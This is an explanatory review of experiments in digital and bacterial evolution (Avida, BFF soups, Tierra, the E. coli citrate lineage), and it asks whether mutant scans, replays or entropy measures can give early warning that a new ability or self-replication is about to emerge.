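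Harmful mutations that later become neutral or helpful are much more common than ones that lead to a major new ability. In simulations of evolving RNA molecules, *From Bad to Good* found that nearly a third of the mutations on the main surviving lineage were harmful when they arose. Later mutations made more than half of these harmful ones neutral or helpful, well before the harmful ones had spread through the population. An observer who sampled only the common types would rarely see one of these mutations while it was still harmful.

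### Testing every nearby mutant

Knowing that a mutation is harmful tells us little about where it might lead. But in a computer, an experimenter can make the possible next mutations and see what they do. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) created every program that differed from an evolved Avida program by one or two substitutions. For a genome of 100 instructions, that meant more than three million mutants. The number of mutants with a given ability measures how accessible that ability is within one or two substitutions, even if no program in the population has it yet.

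Kumawat and colleagues alternated between two environments, each of which rewarded some functions that the other penalised. When the environment switched about every 30 generations, the final programs had a median of about 45,800 mutants fully adapted to the other environment. After evolution in one of the constant environments, the median was 1. Tests of single mutants along the lineages showed that many mutants suited to the next environment already existed before the switch. When the environment switched every 300 generations, such mutants became common only gradually after the switch. The number of these mutants was therefore an early sign of adaptation under the faster schedule but not the slower one.

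It also worked only for abilities that earlier environments had rewarded. When the researchers offered 127 new functions instead, programs with equal mutation rates gained them at about the same speed, regardless of their earlier environment. Programs that had evolved higher mutation rates gained more of them. The mutation rate was the better indicator of how readily a population would gain new abilities, but it didn't show which ones.

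In the case study, a scan of mutants could have given about 1,100 updates' notice of EQU, but only if it included double mutants. The lineage's program from update 26,343 was two substitutions away from the first program that performed EQU. Testing its 1,500 single-substitution mutants would not have revealed this route, because EQU needed both changes, but testing its 1.1 million double mutants would have. A single-substitution scan could have found the route only by starting from the harmful mutant, which appeared 13 updates before EQU.

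A population can have a route to EQU and still be unlikely to take it soon. If this pair had been the only route, the average wait would have been about 14,000 generations, yet EQU appeared in fewer than 200. Either this population was lucky or it had many other routes. Fifty similar pairs would cut the average wait to about 280 generations, so an observer would need to count the routes as well as find one.

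Scanning populations that never evolved EQU would show how often routes to EQU are available but unused. Restarting runs from saved ancestors would test whether having more routes makes EQU more likely to evolve. The experimenter would still have to know which ability to look for, and the mutants would have to behave the same way in the test as in the population. Lehman and colleagues describe Avida programs that behaved differently when tested.

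## Replaying evolution to find when a new ability became likely

Counting the mutants near a program shows how many routes lead to an ability, but not how often populations take them. Replay experiments measure that directly. The experimenter takes a population that evolved the ability and restarts it at several points in its history, from either a single ancestor or the whole population, with fresh random numbers each time. If $k$ of the $n$ replays from one point succeed, the estimated potentiation is

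$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{with standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

A plot of these estimates against the starting points shows when the ability became likely. With 50 replays per starting point and a true probability of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so small rises are hard to tell from noise.

In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment in which the history of life is replayed from the start. He doubted that humans would evolve again, and he regretted that nobody could try it. Biologists call an outcome historically contingent when it depends on earlier events that did not have to happen. Replays can test for contingency, because a contingent outcome should become more likely once those events have occurred.

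### Citrate use in bacteria

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski introduced the method in 2008 to explain why only one of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations had evolved the ability to use citrate, after more than 30,000 generations. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes two possible explanations. The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population. Or it might have needed several mutations, with the earlier ones making it possible for a later one to produce the ability. Under the first explanation, cells from early and late generations should produce citrate users equally often.

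The researchers ran thousands of replays with cells frozen at 16 points in the population's history. No replay from before generation 20,000 produced citrate users, which favours the second explanation. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells or among 9 trillion cells from 60 early clones. When a search of $N$ cells finds nothing, the true rate is below $3/N$ with 95% confidence, which here means that fewer than about one ancestral cell in 2.8 trillion gained the ability.

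Successes were rare even in the later replays, so the replays could date the change only roughly. The largest rise in the 2008 data was from 0 successes in 30 replays at generation 31,500 to 4 in 30 at generation 32,000, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024). If the chance of success had been the same at both points, a difference at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

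Later work suggests two changes that made citrate use more likely to evolve. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes part of this potentiation to the cells' adaptation to acetate, which they release as a by-product and can also eat. The adaptation seems to have altered their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly helpful instead of harmful. Leon and colleagues add that competition had to subside. Early in the experiment, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose kept sweeping through the population and would have displaced any weak citrate users. Once such mutations became rarer, weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

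An observer could have measured that slowdown in adaptation, but it would have been a poor warning sign, because large improvements became rarer across the whole experiment and eleven populations didn't evolve citrate use.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the case shows contingency. Their group had obtained other citrate-using mutants, though Blount and colleagues point out that this took prolonged, intense selection for citrate use. The two results are compatible because potentiation depends on the conditions as well as the genomes, so an ability can be very unlikely to evolve in one environment and fairly easy to obtain in another.

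### Replaying the evolution of learning

Researchers can replay a digital lineage one mutation at a time. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (2023), Ferguson and Ofria did this in Avida, using a simplified version of a task from *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020).

Each program follows a path and can read a cue, a number that indicates the next move. The cue for straight ahead is always 0, so evolution can build the correct response into the genome. The cues for left and right are random numbers between 1 and a million, drawn anew for each program at birth, so a program has to learn them during its life. The first left turn always comes before the first right turn, so the best strategy is to remember the first positive number as "left" and treat any different positive number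 as "right".

A wrong move puts the program in an error state, which it must back out of before trying again. The score is the number of correct moves minus the number of wrong ones, up to 300, and fitness is $1.25^{\text{score}}$. Programs can do fairly well without learning by always guessing the same turn and correcting themselves when it fails. Ferguson and Ofria counted a program as a learner only if it handled more than 90% of the path correctly in each of 100 trials.

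The researchers ran 200 populations for about 3,600 generations each. Sixteen ended with learning, while 140 relied on error correction alone. They then replayed four of the successful lineages, choosing the three that had reached stable learning in the fewest steps and the shortest one that had used error correction on the way. They started 50 replays from every 50th step, up to step 1,000, and then did the same for every step in the stretch where potentiation had risen most. Each replay ran only for as long as the original run had left from that step.

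The original ancestor had about an 8% chance of evolving learning. In each of the four lineages, one step raised the chance by 36 to 64 percentage points.

| Lineage | Step with the largest rise | Change in potentiation | Immediate effect on fitness | Further steps until learning | Learners among its single and double mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | to 92% | none | 53 | from 2 to 9 |
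| B | 104 | from 44% to 80% | helpful | 91 | none before or after |
| C | 279 | up 64 points | harmful | 26 | fewer than before |
| D | 548 | up 50 points | none | 8 | from under 800 to over 100,000 |

Ferguson and Ofria found no obvious signal that would have identified these mutations when they arose, and could explain them only by going back through the programs' code.

### How the mutations raised the odds

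In lineage A, the mutation made an important instruction redundant. Nothing changed at first, but a later mutation could now replace the spare instruction without breaking the program, and at step 516 a mutation turned it into a right turn. At step 525, another mutation made the program use a comparison that had been in the genome since step 432 without affecting fitness. The program could now learn whenever its two random cues were in the right order, which was half the time. At step 537, a mutation replaced that comparison with one that worked for any cues.

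The mutation in lineage C visibly harmed the program. Until then, the program could learn in some trials, using a less-than comparison that worked only when the left cue was smaller than the right one. The mutation replaced this with an equality test, which can tell the cues apart whatever their size, but at first the program couldn't learn at all with it. Six steps later, another mutation used the equality test, and fitness rose far above its earlier level.

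In lineage B, the mutation made the program turn left earlier, which helped immediately because it avoided an endless loop. It also made the program skip a large part of its genome. Ferguson and Ofria suspect that skipping those instructions avoided a pitfall and freed up time, but how this led to learning was too complicated to trace. In lineage D, the mutation added a comparison that did nothing useful until another mutation used it eight steps later.

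A scan of nearby mutants would have worked as a warning in lineage D, where the number of learners within two mutations rose more than a hundredfold. In lineage A, it would have had to detect a rise from 2 to 9 among about 56 million mutants. It would have missed the change in lineage B and pointed the wrong way in lineage C. Even in lineage D, the number of double mutants that could learn had almost tripled over two earlier steps, from 324 to more than 900, but potentiation soon dropped back below 50%.

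Potentiation in lineage A also rose and fell before its final jump. It passed 50% at step 432 but had fallen to 20% by step 480. The program already contained code that could store the left cue, but nothing used it, so mutations could break it without lowering fitness. Neutral changes during a plateau can therefore make a later ability less likely as well as more likely.

### Fifty more lineages

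The results from four lineages could be due to chance, so Ferguson repeated the experiment on a larger scale and with a harder task, in which either turn could come first. Of 4,000 populations, 50 (1.25%) ended with learning. The largest single-step rise in each lineage ranged from 20 to 88 points and averaged 42. In at least 44 of the 50 lineages, one mutation could account for the rise.

Ferguson reports that all 50 rises were statistically significant, but some of the smaller ones may be noise. Each was the largest of about 50 measured changes, and the test didn't correct for that selection. With 50 replays per step, the largest of 50 changes would be around 22 percentage points by chance even if potentiation stayed at 50%, so a gradual climb could appear to contain a small jump. The evidence for sudden rises is much stronger in the 32 lineages where the p-value was 0.001 or less, since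 that threshold roughly corrects for choosing the largest of 50.

Ferguson looked for properties that would reveal these steps as they happened. Of the 50 steps, 28 had no significant effect on fitness, 21 raised it and one lowered it by less than 1%. Forty-three left the program in the same broad category of behaviour. An increase in fitness is a poor clue because it was about as common among these steps (42%) as among all the steps in the lineage that led to EQU (41%), though EQU is a different task. The search covered only fitness and broad behaviour, so some other measurement might have worked.

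### From single ancestors to whole populations

Replaying a lineage exaggerates how suddenly the odds change for the population. Each of Ferguson's replays started with a population containing only copies of one ancestor, but in the original run that ancestor began as a single program among up to 3,600. If its mutation was neutral, the mutation had only about a 1 in 3,600 chance of taking over. The population's potentiation would therefore have barely moved when the mutation arose, then climbed as the mutation spread.

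Escondo and Ferguson (2026) measured this bias in *Summarizing Populations* using bit strings, whose entire populations are easy to save and copy. Replays from the winning lineage consistently gave higher potentiation than replays from exact copies of the whole population, while replays from the most common genome gave lower potentiation. The jumps in the Avida lineages are therefore probably earlier and larger than those in the whole population. The bacterial replays, which started from single clones, probably erred in the other direction.

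Potentiation can still jump when researchers replay entire populations. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, August 2026) applied the method to an evolutionary search for a program that labels a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Three of 1,000 populations solved the problem within 200 generations, and another 529 had a best score of exactly 75% of the training cases. The researchers saved each successful population in full at every generation and ran 100 replays from each copy.

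| Generation at which the population solved the problem | Largest rise in potentiation | Best score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | from 1% to 40%, at generation 39 | stayed at 75% |
| 120 | from 5% to 62%, at generation 93 | rose from 75% to 76% |
| 172 | at generation 170, in the event that produced the solution | had been stuck at 99% |

Ferguson and Lalejini compared potentiation with only one population property, the best score, which predicted it poorly. In the population that solved the problem first, an earlier rise in the score from 48% to 75% hardly changed the odds of success. The population that solved it last reached a score of 99% without becoming any more likely to succeed. The researchers leave open whether diversity or particular kinds of variation would predict potentiation better.

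The jump at generation 39 is especially puzzling because the dominant lineage didn't mutate then. A useful mutation may have already been there, and its carrier happened to leave many offspring. If so, an observer who watched only for new mutations would have missed the event.

In another experiment, Ferguson found that a visible event, a jump to a new fitness peak, did make a further jump about ten times as likely. The model was a line of 512 individuals, each with a single number as its genome. A lineage needed six mutations to reach the next peak, which was ten times as fit as the last. The first five mutations each cut fitness by about 11%. Of 500,000 populations, 1.3% reached a new peak within 5,000 generations. Of those that did, 13.9% reached another within the next 5,000.

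The second jump was easier because the first one was still spreading. At the edge of the spreading group, an individual with five harmful mutations was 5.6 times as fit as the old type next to it, so it could keep multiplying. Elsewhere, its better-adapted relatives would soon have displaced it. The median wait for the second jump was 401 generations, which leaves some lead time. However, 86% of these warnings would have been false alarms, and Ferguson chose extreme fitness differences to make the effect clear.

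### Potentiation as a live warning

Ferguson mostly replayed lineages that had evolved learning. Potentiation had to rise in these lineages, because each began with a low chance of evolving learning and ended up with it. It is more informative that much of the rise often happened in one step. Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. Seven never exceeded a 6% chance, but one reached 46%. These ten don't provide a false-alarm rate for ordinary runs, because Ferguson picked two from each of five kinds of final behaviour.

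Probability theory does put a limit on false alarms. Suppose an observer knows the true potentiation of the whole population, measured up to a fixed end date. That number already takes into account everything that might happen next, so on average it neither rises nor falls from one generation to the next. If it starts at $p_0$, the chance that it ever reaches a level $q$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{p_0}{q}.$$

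If populations start with a 1.25% chance of evolving the ability, at most 2.5% of them ever reach a 50% chance, or about 100 of Ferguson's 4,000. At least half of those go on to succeed, so an alarm at 50% would be false no more than half the time. It would also come before every success, except where a single event takes the population from below 50% straight to the ability, as may have happened at generation 170 in the program search.

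So potentiation would be an excellent warning sign if an observer could measure it during the run. Ferguson and Lalejini consider that intractable, because replaying the rest of a run many times takes longer than letting it finish. That delay rules out the method for an engineer who wants a solution sooner, but someone who wants to prevent an ability could pause the run and let isolated copies go ahead. Some of the copies might evolve the ability, so they would need to be contained.

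If potentiation is 50%, five replays are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 10% it takes 29, and at 1% it takes 299. Each replay has to run for as long as the observer wants to look ahead, and with large AI models even five could cost too much. But unlike scanning mutants for a known ability, replays can reveal behaviour nobody thought to look for.

Testing for partial versions of the ability takes less computation than replaying evolution. In the 2023 experiment, 18 of the 200 populations evolved learning at some point, including two that later lost it. Another 16 ended with programs that learned in some trials but not all. If every learner had first gone through a partial stage, a population that showed partial learning would have had at most a 53% chance of evolving full learning, compared with 9% for all populations. The true figure is probably lower, since other populations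 may have gained partial learning and lost it again. In lineage A, this sign would have come 12 steps before full learning, but lineage D was still using plain error correction eight steps before it learned.

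## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

In Avida, the first program can already copy itself, and in the bit-string models the computer does the copying. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) removed both aids and filled a computer's memory with random bytes to see whether self-copying programs would arise.

The "soup" began as 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single 128-byte program, and split the result back in two. Programs were not selected by any fitness score. They were in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are BFF instructions, and the rest do nothing when the computer reaches them. Since instructions and data share the same memory, a running program can rewrite itself and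 its partner.

Two pointers, called heads, start at the first byte of the joined pair. A loop of five instructions is enough to copy a program onto its partner:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `[` | Starts the loop |
| `{` | Moves the write head one place left; from the first byte, this takes it round to the last byte of the pair |
| `.` | Copies the byte at the read head to the write head |
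| `>` | Moves the read head one place right |
| `]` | Returns to the start of the loop unless the byte at the read head is zero |

The first pass copies byte 1 to place 128, the second copies byte 2 to place 127, and so on. After 64 passes, the partner contains the first program backwards. If the program reads the same in both directions, the partner is an exact copy, and each can overwrite a new partner in the next epoch.

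### A long wait and a quick takeover

Replicators took over the soup in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs, but in only 3 of 1,000 runs within the first 128. Once a replicator appears in a soup of $n$ programs, it needs roughly $\log n$ steps to reach half of them, or 16 epochs if its numbers double every epoch. In one run, the researchers traced where every byte came from and found that a replicator arose at about epoch 2,354, so the wait was nearly 150 times as long as a 16-epoch takeover.

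These figures give little reason to think that a takeover becomes more likely as the soup ages. If takeovers occurred in 0.3% of runs in every stretch of 128 epochs, about 31% of runs would have one within 16,000 epochs, and a constant rate of 0.4% would produce roughly the observed 40%. But three early takeovers are too few to rule out a severalfold rise in the rate.

When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one working replicator in a random soup, it took over in 22% of runs. Mutation or an unlucky encounter can destroy a lone replicator before it multiplies. If replicators that arise on their own did equally well, 78% of takeovers would follow at least one failed replicator. Random mutation isn't essential, since takeovers still happened in about half of the runs without it.

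### Order in the soup before a takeover

To track the soup as a whole, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used high-order entropy. It measures how much of the soup's structure comes from the arrangement of its bytes, as opposed to how common each byte value is:

$$H_{\text{high}} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c \;-\; \frac{K}{n}.$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of bytes with value $c$, $n$ is the number of bytes, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the soup. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the soup like a computer file. In a random soup, both terms are about 8 bits per byte, so high-order entropy is close to zero. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the first term is 6 and the second is almost zero, so high-order entropy is about 6.

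A replicator raises this number a lot only once it is common. The soup has 8.4 million bytes, so one extra copy of a program adds at most about 0.00006 bits per byte. When 1% of the programs are copies, the total rise is only about 0.08 bits per byte. From there, if the replicator doubles every epoch, it will reach half of the soup in less than six epochs.

High-order entropy also generally rose early in the runs, long before most takeovers, but 60% of runs had no takeover within 16,000 epochs. If the early rise happens in every run, its false-alarm rate as a warning sign is 100%, and seeing it leaves the chance of a takeover at 40%. The size or speed of the rise might still separate the runs that later had a takeover from those that didn't, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

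Another possible warning sign is the amount of computation. In Nautilus' *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (2024), Agüera y Arcas reports that the number of operations per interaction rises steadily before programs start to replicate. He attributes the rise to short pieces of code that sometimes generate more code. In one run, imperfect replicators were competing by about 2 million interactions, and a replicator that copied its whole 64 bytes emerged at about 5.6 million. That would leave plenty of lead time, but the article gives no figures for runs that never made the transition to replication.

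Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, found a similar order of events in an independent system, Amoeba. First the mix of instructions became biased, then short building blocks spread through memory, and finally some of these blocks could combine into replicators.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a changed mix of bytes makes replicators more likely. In *BFF*, they recorded which bytes the programs wrote shortly before a takeover, then generated random programs from that mix. About one in 1.7 million was a replicator, compared with one in 29 million when all byte values were equally common. The mix is therefore a rough measure of potentiation. However, they took it from soups that were about to change, and failed replicators may have already influenced it.

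Knierim and colleagues also measured the share of bytes that changed in each interaction. In one variant of BFF, this share rose from 1% to about 2% before the takeover and then climbed steeply. In other variants, it tended to stay level until the takeover was under way. An alarm based on the first variant would probably have failed in the others.

*Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) tested whether causal emergence could predict replication in a chemical model of the origin of life. The model simulates clusters of molecules that grow and split, and a cluster counts as a replicator while its composition keeps recurring across generations. Causal emergence is the information that the whole cluster carries about its next state beyond what its parts carry. A neural network used data from the first quarter of each run to predict when the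 cluster would later be replicating. Its predictions were more accurate when the data were causal emergence than when they were molecule counts or other simple measures.

This is better evidence than a rise noticed in hindsight, but it concerns when replicators appear. Replicators emerged consistently in the simulations and were present 88% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in runs where none appears. When Pigozzi and Levin changed the clusters to raise causal emergence, replicators lasted longer, but the first one appeared hardly any sooner.

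The available signs also depend on the programming language. In one experiment by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, on a long tape in Forth, partial replicators appeared before full ones, so an observer could have looked for the partial ones. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the researchers saw no replicators arise, although it is possible to write one by hand.

Replicators may be too rare in SUBLEQ for a run of that length to find one. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested every possible Avida program of eight instructions and found that only 914 of about 209 billion, or one in 228 million, could copy themselves. No program of seven instructions could. A system's computing power also doesn't determine whether replicators can arise in it. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed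 a system that can carry out any computation but provably cannot support self-replication beyond trivial copying.

### Replicators that appear without taking over

The 2024 study detected replicators by their effect on the whole soup, so it could miss those that died out. Knierim and colleagues built a test for individual programs. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five rounds. The test repeats this process several times, and a program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

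With this test, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions. In the 2024 soup, that many interactions would take about 38 epochs. If replicators had arisen there at that rate, each with a 22% chance of taking over, about half of the runs would have changed within 128 epochs, but only 3 in 1,000 did. The two studies used different variants of BFF, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that most replicators that arise by themselves are much worse at spreading than the one the researchers planted.

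A direct test can therefore give much earlier warning than high-order entropy, but many of its alarms would lead to nothing. Like a scan of Avida mutants, it also requires knowing which ability to look for.

Knierim and colleagues then separated the appearance of replicators from their spread in an experiment. They tracked merges, in which a program copies neighbouring bytes together for the first time, and cancelled any interaction that built merges on top of earlier merges beyond a set depth. Replicators still appeared, somewhat later under tight limits, but they could not take over. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) reports a similar effect in a related model after a change to one rule about where programs may start. A replicator kept arising but settled at a level only slightly above that expected by chance. A soup can therefore already be able to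 produce replicators even when few are visible.

These results also weaken the idea that replicators need a long build-up in which smaller pieces of code combine. In BFF, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs had been tested. Knierim and colleagues needed to test only 450,000 when they generated programs at random with half of the bytes drawn from the instructions. Adding the byte value 64, which makes it easier to place the two heads one program apart, cut this to 94,000. The soup did become better at producing replicators than uniform random sampling, but a simple change to the mix of bytes improved the odds more.

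### When programs also have to solve problems

Once programs can copy themselves, they can evolve other abilities. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in one experiment. They ran 524,288 random 32-byte programs on a simulated Z80, a 1970s microprocessor with no multiply instruction. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate, such as $2x$, $x^2+x$ or $x^3$.

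Before an interaction, the computer tested a program on three random inputs. A program that answered all three correctly was certain to interact, apart from a deduction for running time. This deduction led some programs to halt early during the test. A program that failed interacted only 30% of the time. Passing the test did not copy the program, so a correct solution could spread only if its program could also copy itself. Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved when at least 10% of the programs in the group gave the right answer for all 16 possible inputs.

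Several kinds of replicator evolved, and they differed in how much room they left for anything else:

| Replicator | How it copies | Bytes needed, out of 32 | When it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load–Push | Writes out its own code two bytes at a time | 32 | First |
| LDIR | Uses one instruction that copies the whole program | As few as 4 | After Load–Push |
| LDD | Copies one byte at a time in a loop | About 11 | Only with LDIR disabled, and much more slowly |

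The number of solved tasks fell as Load–Push replicators spread, because these replicators had no room for solutions and overwrote programs that could solve tasks. The number recovered and grew once LDIR replicators took over. Cicala and colleagues report that LDIR replicators always emerged before this growth. An observer who tracked only solved tasks would have seen a decline and then a recovery, but not that the programs now had far more room to improve.

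The change in copying came first because it removed the obstacle to solving tasks. A Load–Push program could gain a solution only by overwriting part of the code that copied it. An LDIR program could have 28 spare bytes, and it copied whatever was in them. Mutations in those bytes could then produce solutions without stopping the program from replicating.

LDIR replicators also had an advantage that did not depend on the tasks. A random mutation misses four essential bytes out of 32 at least 87% of the time, and in tests LDIR programs kept copying correctly after mutations more often than the other two kinds. They still took over when the researchers removed the tasks, but more slowly, even though every program could then interact at the full rate. With LDIR disabled, the tasks made a bigger difference. LDD replicators consistently took over with tasks, but without them the takeover was still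 incomplete after ten million epochs.

Counting programs that contain the two-byte LDIR code would have been an easy way to watch for this change. A random soup of this size contains about 250 such programs by chance, so an alarm based on this count would need a threshold well above that. It would also miss LDD and any other compact replicator that the observer had not thought of. A broader measure, such as how many bytes a program can lose and still copy itself, would cover them all.

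The spread of LDIR replicators was a warning sign that more tasks would be solved, but it didn't indicate which ones. The replicators took over in nearly every run, and most runs went on to solve the linear tasks, but only 4% to 7% solved any given cubic task. Because the takeover was so common, observing it could hardly raise the estimated chance of a cubic solution.

### Why partial credit did not help and exchange did

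Giving programs partial credit made no significant difference to the number of tasks they solved. Cicala and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a score for how close a program's answers were, which seems an obvious way to make progress more gradual and easier to see.

A program's answers can be close to correct even when its code is of little use. For the task $x^2$, a program that calculates $13x$ is off by an average of 25.5 over the 16 inputs. Under the graded rule, it would have an 86% chance of interacting, before any deduction for running time, yet it may not contain the loop needed to square a number. Even a program whose answers were spread evenly over the 256 possible outputs would have a 65% chance, so a correct program has a smaller advantage than under the pass-or-fail test.

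Exchange between groups helped much more. Normally, 5% of a program's potential partners came from the whole soup instead of its own neighbourhood. With no exchange, the groups solved nothing harder than linear tasks. At 50%, exchange hindered the evolution of harder solutions. Devoting the entire soup to one task at a time gave each task 32 times as many programs but did not make up for the lack of exchange. Across the whole set of tasks, these populations solved at most 15 of the simplest ones.

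A program that arrived from another group could bring working code for a related task, along with the ability to copy itself. A group could therefore make no visible progress for a long time and then improve because of a solution that evolved elsewhere. To anticipate this, an observer would need to track the group's own scores, the other groups, and the exchange of programs between groups.

It was not obvious which groups to watch. Cicala and colleagues traced which solved groups had most recently passed material to each new solver. They used a common route to design a training sequence that started with $2x$, $x^2+x$ and $2x^2+x$. This sequence did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than one that started with $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. The tracing shows where a lineage recently picked up material, but the code that solved the task may have come from an earlier ancestor or a later mutation.

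When the researchers built copying into the system, programs no longer needed any bytes for it and solved more of the hard tasks. Solve rates for each cubic task rose to between 21% and 31%. The routes also became more predictable, since most runs reached a given task from the same earlier one. The routes varied more when copying had to evolve, even compared with built-in runs whose mutation rate was as high or higher. Past runs would therefore have been a poorer guide to which group to watch when copying had to evolve.

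## Parasites in Tierra and the later slowdown of novelty

In the soups of random code, programs spread by overwriting one another. Tierra prevents this but lets every program read and run its neighbours' code, and parasites evolved that depend on that code. The biologist Thomas Ray started each run with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991).

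Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions, and the programs take turns on the processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper removes programs, mostly old ones and ones that make many errors. Survival does not depend on a score. Variation comes from random bit flips, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, plus less frequent background flips across the whole memory. Ray measured time by the number of instructions executed. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill the memory.

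Programs find code by its label. Each call includes a short pattern, and the processor searches outwards in both directions for the matching label, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. The search does not stop at the boundaries between programs.

### How one flipped bit produced a parasite

The ancestor marks its copying code with the label 1100 and the end of its genome with 1110. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turns 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation treats the middle of its genome as the end, so its offspring gets only the first 45 instructions and has no copying code. When the offspring calls for that code, the processor finds a neighbour's and uses it to copy the offspring, which is therefore a parasite.

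Parasites have less to copy than their hosts, which gives them an advantage while hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying code within reach. Their calls fail, the reaper removes them, and the hosts recover.

Ray reports that parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, about as expected from the mutation rates. Copying errors would flip this bit once every 4 to 10 million instructions, and background flips about once every 8 million, so together they would produce the mutation roughly every 3 to 5 million.

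An observer could have found this route to parasitism before starting the run, because the ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each and therefore only 400 single-bit mutants. But testing each mutant alone would have missed the parasite, because the flip also hides the mutant's own copying code. The mutant had to be tested next to a normal program. The ancestor's performance was no warning sign either, since it needed 839 instructions for its first copy and 813 for each later one whether or not parasites were possible.

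The supply of hosts was also measurable. A full memory has one program per 160 instructions, so a parasite would have about two to five hosts within reach. Parasites could therefore have found hosts from about instruction 400,000, usually well before the first parasite appeared.

### Resistance, theft and cheating

Several further types evolved after the first parasites:

| Length | Type | How it copies itself or gains an advantage |
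|---|---|---|
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself and keeps out the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | New parasite | Coexists with a resistant host |
| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Takes over a parasite's processor time and uses it to copy itself |
| 61 | Social program | Can copy itself only beside a similar program |
| 27 | Cheat | Sits between social programs and captures control as it passes from one to the other |

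Hosts of 79 instructions dominated some populations for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing. Ray tested 15 variants of the 51-instruction parasite against one resistant host, and only one variant could persist. As in the bit-string populations, the failed attempts didn't show when a later one would succeed.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. This left populations of close relatives, where programs could rely on similar neighbours, and social programs that did so soon took over. Cheats then appeared that exploited this reliance. By then, an observer who knew only the first parasite's method would have been watching for a different method from the one the cheats used.

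Ray's longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion instructions, favoured neither short nor long genomes. Genome lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then shifted to between 400 and 800 within another 1 or 2 million instructions. Tracking the common genome lengths would have revealed this jump only once it was under way.

Two populations later died out, and a simple calculation could have warned of this. The expected number of copying errors per offspring is the genome length times the error rate, which comes to 0.03 to 0.08 for a genome of 80 instructions. Both populations died shortly after their dominant genome lengths moved into the range of 700 to 1,400 instructions, where the expected number of errors is roughly 0.3 to 1.4. Ray suspects that few if any programs could still produce accurate copies. Another population died when he raised the mutation rate, which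 fits the same explanation.

### Parasites and complex functions in Avida

Parasites evolved by accident in Tierra, but Zaman and colleagues deliberately added them to Avida and compared the results. The earlier comparison, in which 17 populations had EQU against none, came from runs of 500,000 updates. Hosts and parasites began with only the simplest function, NOT. A parasite took 80% of an infected host's processor time, so hosts gained by switching to a function that the parasites lacked.

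Hosts did not escape by switching back and forth between two simple functions, because many parasites could perform four or five functions and could still attack earlier hosts. This left harder functions as the safest escape. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only one resistant host and one successful parasite in each round, so that the parasites no longer collectively retained the ability to attack earlier hosts. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

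Hosts became most complex when the parasites could keep responding to them. When the researchers froze the mix of parasites halfway through, or replayed the changes in the mix from an earlier run, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than in full coevolution. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts lost much of their complexity.

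This suggests watching the parasites to anticipate changes in the hosts. For each function, Zaman and colleagues measured the share of parasites that could not infect a host with it. Over time, the more complex functions became the safest. That indicates the direction of selection, but the published comparison averages over populations, so it doesn't establish whether the 17 populations that evolved EQU differed beforehand from the 33 that didn't.

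The hosts also became better at changing. Single mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The researchers measured this at the end of the runs, so the difference could be a result of earlier switches as well as a sign of later ones.

Coevolution can also remove the pressure that drives it. Parasites died out in 12 of the 50 populations, and in 11 of those, the hosts had already evolved EQU or XOR, both difficult functions. Average complexity settled at about the same level whether hosts began with NOT or EQU. Some levelling off was inevitable because only nine functions were available.

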